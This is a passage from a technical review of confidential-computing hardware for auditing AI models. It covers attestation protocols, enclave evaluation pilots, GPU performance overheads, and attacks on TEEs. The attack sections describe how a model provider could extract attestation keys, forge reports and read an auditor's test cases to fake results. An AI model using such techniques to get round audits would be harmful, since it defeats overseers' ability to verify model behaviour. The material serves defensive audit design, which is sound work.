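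The auditor also has to know which measurement to expect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and the same measurement. The auditor can compile the code itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so, and a single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed source, so the auditor has to trust the chip maker about them.

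Somebody has to publish the approved hashes for models and test materials. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a funding agency sign a list of hashes for its approved model, software, scoring rubric and prompt template when it adopts its policy. The agency would put the list in a transparency log, a public register whose operator can't change old entries unnoticed, so the agency could not later claim that it had approved a different configuration. A mortgage regulator could do the same for a lender's scoring model.

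Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues report in *Confidential Computing Proofs* that a compressed SEV-SNP attestation is about 640 bytes and that a laptop checks it in 13 milliseconds, however long the computation was. An attestation is much smaller than a FlashProve proof and quicker to check because the chip signs a description of the program and its inputs instead of proving the arithmetic. If overheating flips a bit during the computation and the error goes undetected, the TEE may sign a wrong result, whereas a ZK proof would fail to verify.

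TEEs have another advantage for audits. As Russinovich and colleagues point out, several parties can each put private data into the same TEE, while the party that generates a ZK proof has to see all the private inputs. In zkLLMPoT, those inputs include the auditor's test texts.

### Process enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which dates from the mid-2010s, protects a single process so that even the operating system cannot look inside it. Only that process is protected, so the auditor has relatively little code to examine. But early versions had too little protected memory for most machine learning, including language models, which take up gigabytes.

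Newer designs, including SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a complete virtual machine. They run existing software with few changes and can hold much larger models. However, the protected boundary also contains an operating system, and a flaw in it can expose everything inside. Trask and colleagues note that the operating system's builders also have to remove conveniences such as remote login, because an administrator could otherwise log in and change the program after the chip has signed the measurement.

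The designs also differ in whom the auditor has to trust. With TDX or SEV-SNP, Intel or AMD vouches for the chip and a different company usually runs the data centre, while with Nitro, Amazon does both. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a third party has reviewed Amazon's claim that its staff cannot get into the system. That is some reassurance, but the auditor can't check the claim from the attestation.

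None of these designs protects a GPU by itself. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100, which requires a confidential virtual machine. The GPU and the virtual machine set up secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU decrypts the data inside its package and computes on it there. It also has its own identity key, fused in during manufacture, and signs its own report, so the auditor needs to check both this report and the virtual machine's. Nvidia has published only an outline of the design, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between components.

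Large models need several GPUs, but the H100 does not encrypt its direct links to other GPUs, so data has to take a slower, protected route through the host processor (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models of up to 397 billion parameters inside one protected boundary on a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs. They reported a slowdown of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference.

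### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl and colleagues turn these components into an audit with three stages: preparing the model, running the audit and serving users. Each stage starts in a fresh TEE, which generates a key pair and publishes an attestation of its software and public key. Whoever wants to send something secret checks this attestation first. The sender then uses the public key to set up a shared secret key and encrypts the data with that. After this the stages differ:

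| Stage | What each party encrypts | What the TEE hashes | What the chip signs | What goes into the public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | Provider: the full model | The full model and its quantized version | Both hashes | The signed link between the two versions |
| Running the audit | Provider: the quantized model. Auditor: test code and test data | The model; the test code and data | Both hashes and the result | The result and its attestation |
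| Serving users | Provider: the model. User: the prompt | The model | The model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result | Nothing from the conversation |

The preparation stage is optional, for TEEs that are too small for the full model. The TEE quantizes the model, sends the smaller version back to the provider encrypted, and certifies that it came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the provider could then serve the full model and rely on the audit of the quantized one as a valid approximation. The attestation doesn't establish that the approximation is valid, because the two models may still answer differently, as with the rounded copies in ZK proofs.

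In the audit stage, the TEE runs the test code in a sandbox, which prevents both the code and the model from tampering with the measurements. The code can return only one aggregate result, such as an accuracy score. This protects the provider, which cannot inspect the auditor's code and might otherwise worry that it would copy out the weights. The published pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing step, although the accompanying text says that the attestation also covers the result. An implementation must include the result in what is signed, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

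In the third stage, the TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own, so before sending a prompt, a user can see which audit applies. When the provider loads its model, the TEE compares the model's hash with that of the audited model and shuts down if they differ. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives an encrypted answer with a signed receipt for that exchange. A rejected loan applicant could show the receipt to the regulator as evidence of a fault the audit missed. Each user session gets a new virtual machine with empty memory, so nothing remains from the previous user.

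Like proofs of individual answers, this closes the deployment gap only for answers that come with a receipt, so customers' software would have to require and check a receipt for every answer.

### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising documents) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

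| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | No TEE, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The TEE was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost about 48 times as much per token. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the four-core run *without* a TEE.) Most of the slowdown came from running a language model without a GPU, because Nitro Enclaves could not use one. On the same number of cores, the TEE reduced speed by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because the enclave needed a larger rented machine.

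The first three columns use the same model, and their scores differ because the model's output is partly random. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so scores of 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% could differ by chance alone. With a pass mark of 50%, an auditor would have failed one of these runs and passed the other two. The attestation would be valid whether a run passed or failed, so for scores near the pass mark the auditor needs more questions or a margin of error.

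Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's higher scores to its higher precision and a different context size (the amount of text the model can process at once). In a separate test outside the TEE, accuracy was 56.2% with 4-bit weights and 57.5% with 8-bit weights, counting only answers that the scoring program could read.

### Evaluations that organisations have run in enclaves

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined piloted an enclave evaluation with the UK government's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used an H100 and an AMD confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and the test data was five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and data. Staff on each side reviewed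 and approved the code before the real model and data entered the enclave.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Both the model and the data were public, so the pilot tested the procedure without putting any real secrets at risk. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described such tests as limited to a small language model and said that frontier systems would need much more efficient methods.

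Google DeepMind went further in a pilot announced on 27 August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). It put the secret weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with one H100 and an Intel TDX virtual machine on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had processed before. The prompts covered dangerous weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google could not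 see the prompts or the responses.

This arrangement raises a problem that the 2024 pilot avoided. Google's inference code can reveal how the model works, so the evaluator may not be allowed to read it, but code the evaluator can't read could copy the prompts out of the enclave. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues propose letting the owner black out parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include matrix multiplication but not functions that open a network connection.

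The Gemini pilot did not achieve this. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source functions was too much work, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could check all of it. The evaluators also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system independently, because the build requires private signing keys. An enclave ordinarily protects its users unless the cloud operator colludes with the chip maker. In the pilot, Google was the cloud operator, owned the model under test, and checked and signed the attestation through its own service. The pilot is good evidence that Google's evaluation staff did not simply receive the prompts, but weaker evidence against a determined attempt by Google to obtain them.

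The attestation also covers less of the audit than it does in Schnabl and colleagues' design. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and judged them outside the enclave, so no hardware signature covers the final judgment. The procedure does not compare the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. The technical report contains no benchmark scores, so it does not show how safe Gemini is.

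Trask and colleagues next want to extend the method from a single GPU to clusters, since the largest models need many machines. But they regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, much as the earlier pilot suggested. NIST has also begun working with OpenMined to run evaluations with the same software, PySyft, and intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

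An attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded. Asad and colleagues note that the chip measures a program with a back door as accurately as any other, and the measurement doesn't reveal the back door. Someone has to review the code and decide whether to accept its measurement. The launch measurement also can't show whether an attacker took over the program after it started.

The measurement may also miss something that affects how the program runs. Before WhatsApp launched an AI feature that processes private messages in TEEs, the security firm Trail of Bits examined the system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a settings file that the system loaded after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used the file to load malicious code, and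 users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Meta fixed this by restricting what the file may contain. An AI audit could have the same weakness if, for instance, the measured software read the model's hidden instructions from an unmeasured file. The auditor should ask for a list of everything that enters the TEE and check that the software either hashes each item or treats it as potentially malicious.

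A signature also does not make a benchmark any better. In the prototype's toxicity test, a small language model decided which replies were toxic. An attestation can establish that this classifier flagged 2.4% of them, but not that it was right. The chip would also have signed a score calculated under different rules. The 51.4% accuracy on MMLU counts a reply as wrong if the program could not read it. Leaving those replies out raises the score of the same run to 57.4%.

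## The cost of running models inside trusted hardware

Published figures for the slowdown inside a TEE range from under 1% to more than 100%. The highest figures come from hardware now obsolete for language models, and much of the remaining variation comes from software settings.

### Early figures from SGX

Scaramuzza and colleagues report that inference in a TEE takes 1.05 to 2.13 times the resources of plain inference. They attribute these figures to Slalom and Occlumency, two systems for early versions of Intel's SGX that ran small image-recognition networks.

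The upper end comes from *Occlumency* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2019). The enclave had about 90 megabytes of usable memory, while VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, needed about a gigabyte. The processor therefore kept encrypting data and moving it out to ordinary memory and back, which made the networks 6.4 times slower than outside the enclave. Occlumency instead leaves the weights in ordinary memory, copies them in piece by piece and checks each piece against a stored hash. This cut the slowdown to between 22% and 113%, or 72% on average, compared with the same processor without an enclave. An ordinary data-centre GPU ran the networks 18 to 125 times faster than Occlumency.

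*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) sends an enclave's matrix multiplications to an unprotected GPU and checks the answers inside the enclave. To check that $C=AB$, the enclave picks a random vector $s$ and tests whether $Cs=A(Bs)$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product is very unlikely to pass. Slalom ran 4 to 20 times faster than the enclave alone, but much slower than the unprotected GPU. On MobileNet, a network designed for phones, the enclave alone processed 16 images per second, Slalom about 58 and the GPU 900. Scaramuzza and colleagues say that Slalom uses 1.05 to 2 times the resources of unprotected computation, but this figure does not appear in the paper.

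Neither system hides the weights from the machine's operator, so a provider running its model on rented servers would expose the weights to the cloud company. The old figures therefore don't measure the overhead of a confidential audit, even for a small network.

### Measurements on current GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once in an Intel TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode. Both runs used the same disks, model files and GPUs. They rebooted between runs because an earlier job could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next one. One early run without a reboot showed a 16% performance loss on a workload where the true loss was 2%.

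The table gives the main inference results. SGLang, like vLLM, is a program for serving language models. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters.

| GPUs | Model | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang, patched | under 1% in most tests |
| Four | MiniMax-M2.7 | SGLang, patched | 1.5% |
| Eight | MiniMax-M2.7 | SGLang, patched | about 3% |
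| One | Qwen3-8B | SGLang as shipped | 34 to 39% |
| One | Qwen3.5-9B | vLLM as shipped | 33% |

Training on eight GPUs took about 10 to 13% longer in confidential mode. For one model with 41 billion parameters, the slowdown rose to 24% when it was trained with 8-bit numbers.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small performance loss. So does Nvidia, which sells the chips and advertises 98% of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Asad and Grunseid's paired design is sound, however, and they also published the poor results for unpatched software. Their 1 to 3% loss applies to a well-tuned system, and a provider that switches on confidential mode without further work should expect to lose far more.

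Results for the previous generation of GPUs vary just as widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a team at ETH Zurich measured a loss of 4 to 8% for a 7-billion-parameter model on a rented H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on Google's cloud. Throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. (Their paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower throughput, the one measured in confidential mode.) The average wait for the first token grew by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

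*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest slowdown. On an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, the interval between tokens was 35 to 74% longer in confidential mode, which cut generation speed by roughly 26 to 42%. The slowdown was smaller at larger batch sizes, when the GPU handles many requests together.

These three studies used different models, serving software and host machines, so they cannot show how much each of these contributed to the spread. Wang and colleagues did no low-level profiling and say they cannot trace their loss to a particular component. They did find that the larger model's throughput stopped growing at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, but was still rising slightly between 32 and 40 in normal mode. A provider that measures the penalty under light load could therefore buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest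 starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity, then testing with real traffic.

Even a 42% loss means buying about 1.7 times as many GPUs, whereas FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely affects the arithmetic inside the GPU. The cost comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between chips.

To run a language model on a GPU, the host processor sends it a series of small programs, called kernels, each of which performs a step such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid measured the time to submit one kernel as 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The added delay of about 12 microseconds is tiny, but a model needs many kernels for every token.

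They then wrote a test program that imitates a language model generating one token for each of eight requests. It has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one at the output, which makes 181 kernels. They ran it in two ways:

| How the host submits the kernels | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.4 |
| All together, as a recorded graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

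A graph here is a recording of the whole sequence of kernels, which the host can start with one command. The GPU does the same arithmetic either way, so nearly all the extra time in the first row comes from submitting the kernels separately.

At 12 microseconds each, 181 submissions would add about 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured difference is 3.7 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor, and they measured about 31 microseconds per submission when all eight GPUs were in one confidential group. Their formula (submissions times 12 microseconds) is therefore better for explaining where the extra time comes from than for predicting how much there will be.

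Real serving software falls between the two rows. vLLM records its graph in pieces, breaking it at every attention layer, so the host still has to submit many pieces for each token. In the vLLM test from the first table, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds per step. Asad and Grunseid divide this by 12 microseconds to get about 185 submissions and treat the result as confirmation of their formula. They don't report a separate count of the submissions, which would be stronger confirmation. Because the delay is roughly fixed per step, they expect vLLM's penalty to shrink with larger batches, which take longer to compute.

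The loss in unpatched SGLang has a different cause. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the host. Normally SGLang starts the next step during this transfer, but in confidential mode the host has to wait for the encrypted copy to finish. With 64 simultaneous requests, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The patch moves the copying to a separate thread so that the next step can start before the copy finishes. On Qwen2.5-72B, the patch reduced the loss to within measurement noise in tests that varied the number of requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

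### Several GPUs and short answers

When a model is spread over several GPUs, the encrypted links between them add overhead that software can't remove. On the B200s, encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18%. The effect depends on how often the GPUs exchange results. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer and have to combine their results before the next layer can start. This is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3% on eight GPUs but only 1.5% on four. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

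The exchange adds the most overhead while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs then have to combine results for every token in it. A longer answer spreads this overhead over more tokens. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by about two percentage points, but the difference between the two figures is much larger than that.

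The headline figure of 3% is for the longer answers. Many audits need only a one-letter answer to a long question, as in a multiple-choice benchmark, or no generated answer, as when measuring the loss on existing text. For such audits on several GPUs, 14% is probably a better starting estimate.

Long prompts can raise or lower the penalty, depending on how the model is split across devices. In a test with 256-token answers and some optimisations switched off, prompts were lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The penalty rose from 9.0% to 14.5% for MiniMax-M2.7, which used tensor parallelism for its attention layers, but fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-397B, which ran without tensor parallelism. A provider that expects to audit a model on long documents can therefore reduce the penalty considerably by choosing how to split the model.

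### Costs that throughput leaves out

These percentages apply only if the provider has suitable chips. Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists three generations that support attestation: Hopper (including the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older A100 does not support it, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. A provider that serves its model on A100s would have to move it to other hardware for the audit. The attestation would then describe a machine that the provider's customers never use, and small differences in arithmetic between the chips could change some answers.

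For several Hopper GPUs to work together in confidential mode, Nvidia requires particular versions of its driver and firmware, one of two supported hypervisors, and specific releases of the Ubuntu operating system.

For a small model, a provider may not need a GPU. The ETH team ran a 7-billion-parameter model on recent Intel processors with built-in matrix units and lost less than 10% of throughput to the TEE. At Google's spot prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token when it handled few requests at a time, and the two broke even at a batch size of 128. This is a far better result for processors than the Nitro prototype's, which had only four cores. (Intel supported the study and supplied hardware.)

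Nvidia also promises that customers can move a workload into a TEE without changing its code. The code will run, but engineers may have to change it anyway to avoid the losses of a third or more seen in unpatched software. This work is harder in confidential mode, which disables detailed profiling and some of the GPU's timers because precise timings could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to replace the timer that their serving software uses to choose the fastest kernels because it had become unreliable. On Intel processors, the ETH team found that one memory setting meant to speed up machine learning raised the TEE's overhead from about 5% to 42%.

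Confidential mode is a bigger obstacle for models too large for one server, because it blocks the direct network transfers that GPUs in different machines normally use to exchange data. The data has to pass through the host processors instead. The ETH team cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid did not test models spread over several servers, so their low percentages do not apply to them.

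They did not measure attestation or start-up time either. Schambach and colleagues timed the attestation of a TDX virtual machine and its H200 at an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. That figure is probably optimistic, because the same machine produced and checked the evidence and already had the certificates stored. The researchers also skipped some checks because their processor was a pre-production model and their software didn't recognise all of the GPU's measurements.

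Encryption slows the loading of a model's weights onto the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers from host to GPU at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without encryption. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, so loading it would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3. This adds little to an audit that runs thousands of prompts in one session, because the model is loaded only once. But the design by Schnabl and colleagues gives each user session a new virtual machine, so a provider that followed it literally would have to reload the model for every session.

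## Attacks on trusted hardware and what they mean for an audit

Before relying on a TEE, an auditor should ask who physically holds the machine. Chip makers designed TEEs for customers who rent servers from a cloud company and don't want its staff or software to read their data. Asad and colleagues explain that in AMD's design, the customer trusts the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware but doesn't trust it to run the hypervisor honestly. In an audit, the server may belong to the provider whose claims the auditor doubts. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four attacks that let whoever controls a server read protected data or forge attestations. Three need physical access and cheap equipment, and the fourth needs only software.

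A provider that holds the machine could use such an attack to steal the auditor's test cases or fake a good result. If the auditor holds the machine, it could steal the provider's weights. An independent cloud company could steal from both but has less reason to. The Gemini pilot had no such company.

### Why the 2025 attacks worked

Most of a program's data sits in memory modules outside the processor and travels to and from the processor over the memory bus, a set of electrical connections that anyone who opens the server can reach. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt this traffic deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext.

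Suppose a lender's program writes either "approve" or "reject" to the same address for every applicant. Someone watching the memory bus sees the same two ciphertexts recur. If they know that one applicant got a loan, they can read every other decision without breaking the encryption.

Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way. A program that signs a message often processes its secret key a few bits at a time, using each piece to look up an entry in a table. An observer who has learned to recognise the encrypted entries can see which ones the program fetches and reconstruct the key from them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation.

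Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), that version's encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write, so identical data looked different once encrypted. Intel gave up this protection when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large language model needs the extra memory, so an auditor can't simply return to the older design.

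### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) |
| Equipment cost | under $1,000 | about $50 | under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records traffic |
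| What the researchers obtained on Intel chips | SGX attestation key | Read and write access to SGX memory; the key behind SGX attestation | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation |
| What they obtained on AMD chips | Not attacked | A way round SEV-SNP attestation | A signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine |

Earlier research had put the cost of watching a memory bus at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, extracting a key takes under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 minutes with TEE.fail.

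The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Battering RAM can change protected data or replace it with an older copy. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a start-up check for two addresses that lead to the same place in memory. The Battering RAM interposer passes this check because it begins redirecting addresses only after start-up.

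SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, as Sakurai points out, so an attacker who watches the bus can steal them. On AMD's newest server processors at the time, TEE.fail extracted a key that ordinary encryption software was using inside a virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. These processors had a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the bus. Such an attack could still expose an auditor's test cases, because the private key that decrypts them is also in the virtual machine's memory.

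### A root secret extracted by software alone

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed how to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan, sold as the EPYC 7003 series, was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack needs no interposer, but it requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware. A provider has both on its own server.

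To give each firmware version its own signing key, the chip stores a root seed $s_{\text{root}}$ in fuses and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. For the first layer of firmware, with version number $v$, the result is

$$s_v=H^{255-v}(s_{\text{root}})$$

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function $H$. Version 10 can work out the seed for version 9 by hashing once more. Version 9 can't work out the seed for version 10, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. An attacker who takes over version 9 can therefore sign only as version 9 or older, and an auditor who insists on version 10 will reject the report.

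Shen and Qin got past this design in two steps. They first exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD had responded by changing its firmware and raising the version number, but the chip's faulty start-up code is permanent, and Milan does not stop its owner from reinstalling old firmware. AMD had also blocked software from reading the root seed, but not from writing to the fuses. In the second step, which they call BadFuse, Shen and Qin used this write access to recover the seed. With it, they can derive the key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released.

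AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD dealt with in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on that earlier flaw. BadFuse does depend on it, but that does not protect an auditor when the provider can install the old firmware itself. Checking for a recent firmware version in the report doesn't help either, since a forged report can contain any version. The safest course is to refuse attestations from Milan chips unless the auditor has good reason to trust everyone who has controlled them. AMD's next two generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step.

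Researchers have found several other software attacks on SEV-SNP. AMD has generally answered these with firmware or microcode updates that raise the version number, so an auditor can require the fixed version. This check works only while the root seed remains secret.

### Forging an attestation

Suppose a lender has extracted an attestation key from an Intel server and now faces an audit of its scoring model. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the lender forges a report containing that number, the launch measurement of the approved audit program and a public key of its own. It signs the report with the extracted key. The signature traces back to Intel's root key, the firmware status is current and the measurement matches the expected one, so the auditor accepts the report and encrypts its test cases with the lender's public key. The lender can then read the test cases and return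 a fairness gap of 0.01 without running the model.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the central step by signing arbitrary SGX and TDX reports outside any TEE. The Ritual engineer's essay describes one of their forged TDX reports, which contained nonsensical measurements but still passed Intel's verification at the highest trust level. An auditor who compares the measurement with an expected value would reject that report, but a real forger would copy the approved measurement, which is public in a reproducible build.

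A stolen key also works on any computer. The lender could take the key from a spare machine in its office instead of attacking the server it presents for the audit. An auditor who accepts reports from every genuine Intel chip therefore relies on nobody having stolen a key from any of them.

Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation, without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, alongside a forged report for the processor. This let them run a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection. In the set-up they attacked, the GPU's report proved only that a genuine GPU existed somewhere. An auditor would have had to rely on the processor's report to know that the GPU was in the same machine, so checking both reports does not help if the processor's is forged.

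### Stolen data, false results and old attestations

An attack on a TEE can break secrecy, integrity or both. If someone copies a model's weights or an auditor's test cases, no later repair can make them secret again. The audit result may still be correct, provided that the provider did not get the test cases in time to prepare for them. An attack that breaks only integrity reveals no secrets, but it can produce a false result that may put an unfair model into use. The auditor can correct that result by repeating the audit on an uncompromised machine.

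After an attacker steals an attestation key, the auditor may accept invented results and may send secrets to an impostor. The stolen key doesn't by itself decrypt data the auditor previously sent to a genuine TEE, because the TEE decrypts with a different key. But an attacker who watches the memory bus could take that second key directly. Chuang and colleagues did so on Secret, a blockchain network that runs private programs in SGX. They took a key from one machine and used it to get the network's master key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data.

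Past results become doubtful once the auditor learns that a key has leaked. If the auditor filed a report in June and the theft was discovered in September, the report's signature would still be mathematically valid, but a forger with the key could have produced an identical one and written any date into the report. If the chip maker revokes the certificate, people will stop accepting new reports from that chip, but they still won't know which old reports are genuine.

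An auditor can still rely on an old attestation if there is independent evidence of when it existed, such as an entry in a public log that the provider cannot alter, and good reason to believe that nobody had stolen the key by then. If a neutral data centre guarded the server until August and then sold it to someone who then extracted its key, an attestation logged in June remains good evidence. If the provider has owned the server from the start, it could have extracted the key on the first day, so there is no date before which the server's attestations can be trusted. An auditor should therefore log each attestation promptly and record which chip signed it and who held that chip. A ZK proof avoids this problem because it does not depend on a signing key hidden in the provider's machine.

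Some chips also make the machine harder to repair. The owner of an Intel server can perform a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity. A verifier that accepts only the new identity will then reject reports signed under the old one. The reset doesn't prevent a second theft if the same party keeps control of the machine. A Milan chip's root seed is stored in its fuses, so a firmware update can't replace it.

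### Intel's and AMD's position

Intel and AMD both say that the physical attacks fall outside what their products protect against. Intel (2025) refers to its 2021 paper, which already stated this limit, and does not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws). Intel takes the same position on the newer DDR5 servers in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says it will not release fixes for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

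Neither company could easily fix the underlying problem in existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. It recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. An integrity check can detect altered data, but it doesn't stop an observer from recognising repeated ciphertexts. AMD has occasionally addressed attacks outside its stated limits. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 against a different attack that also required physical access.

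The companies' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since a thief would have to get past the data centre's guards and open a running machine. It is much less helpful when the suspected attacker controls the data centre. Chuang and colleagues make a similar criticism of blockchain projects that use TEEs so that users need not trust the operator, even though the chip makers assume a trustworthy operator. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, could read confidential transactions and trade ahead of them without detection. A provider auditing itself on its own servers would be in the same position as a BuilderNet operator. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected, but a standard attestation does not include that information.

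### Proving that the machine is in a data centre

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence of location to the attestation. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component separate from the processor's TEE. The TPM records which software the machine loaded and signs the record. Cloud companies also offer virtual versions. In the scheme, the cloud company certifies the TPM's key, and the TEE's report and the TPM's record refer to each other. The auditor checks that they match, which is meant to stop a provider from combining a report from its own server with location evidence from a rented one. The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. SEV-SNP does not yet offer the detailed measurements the scheme needs.

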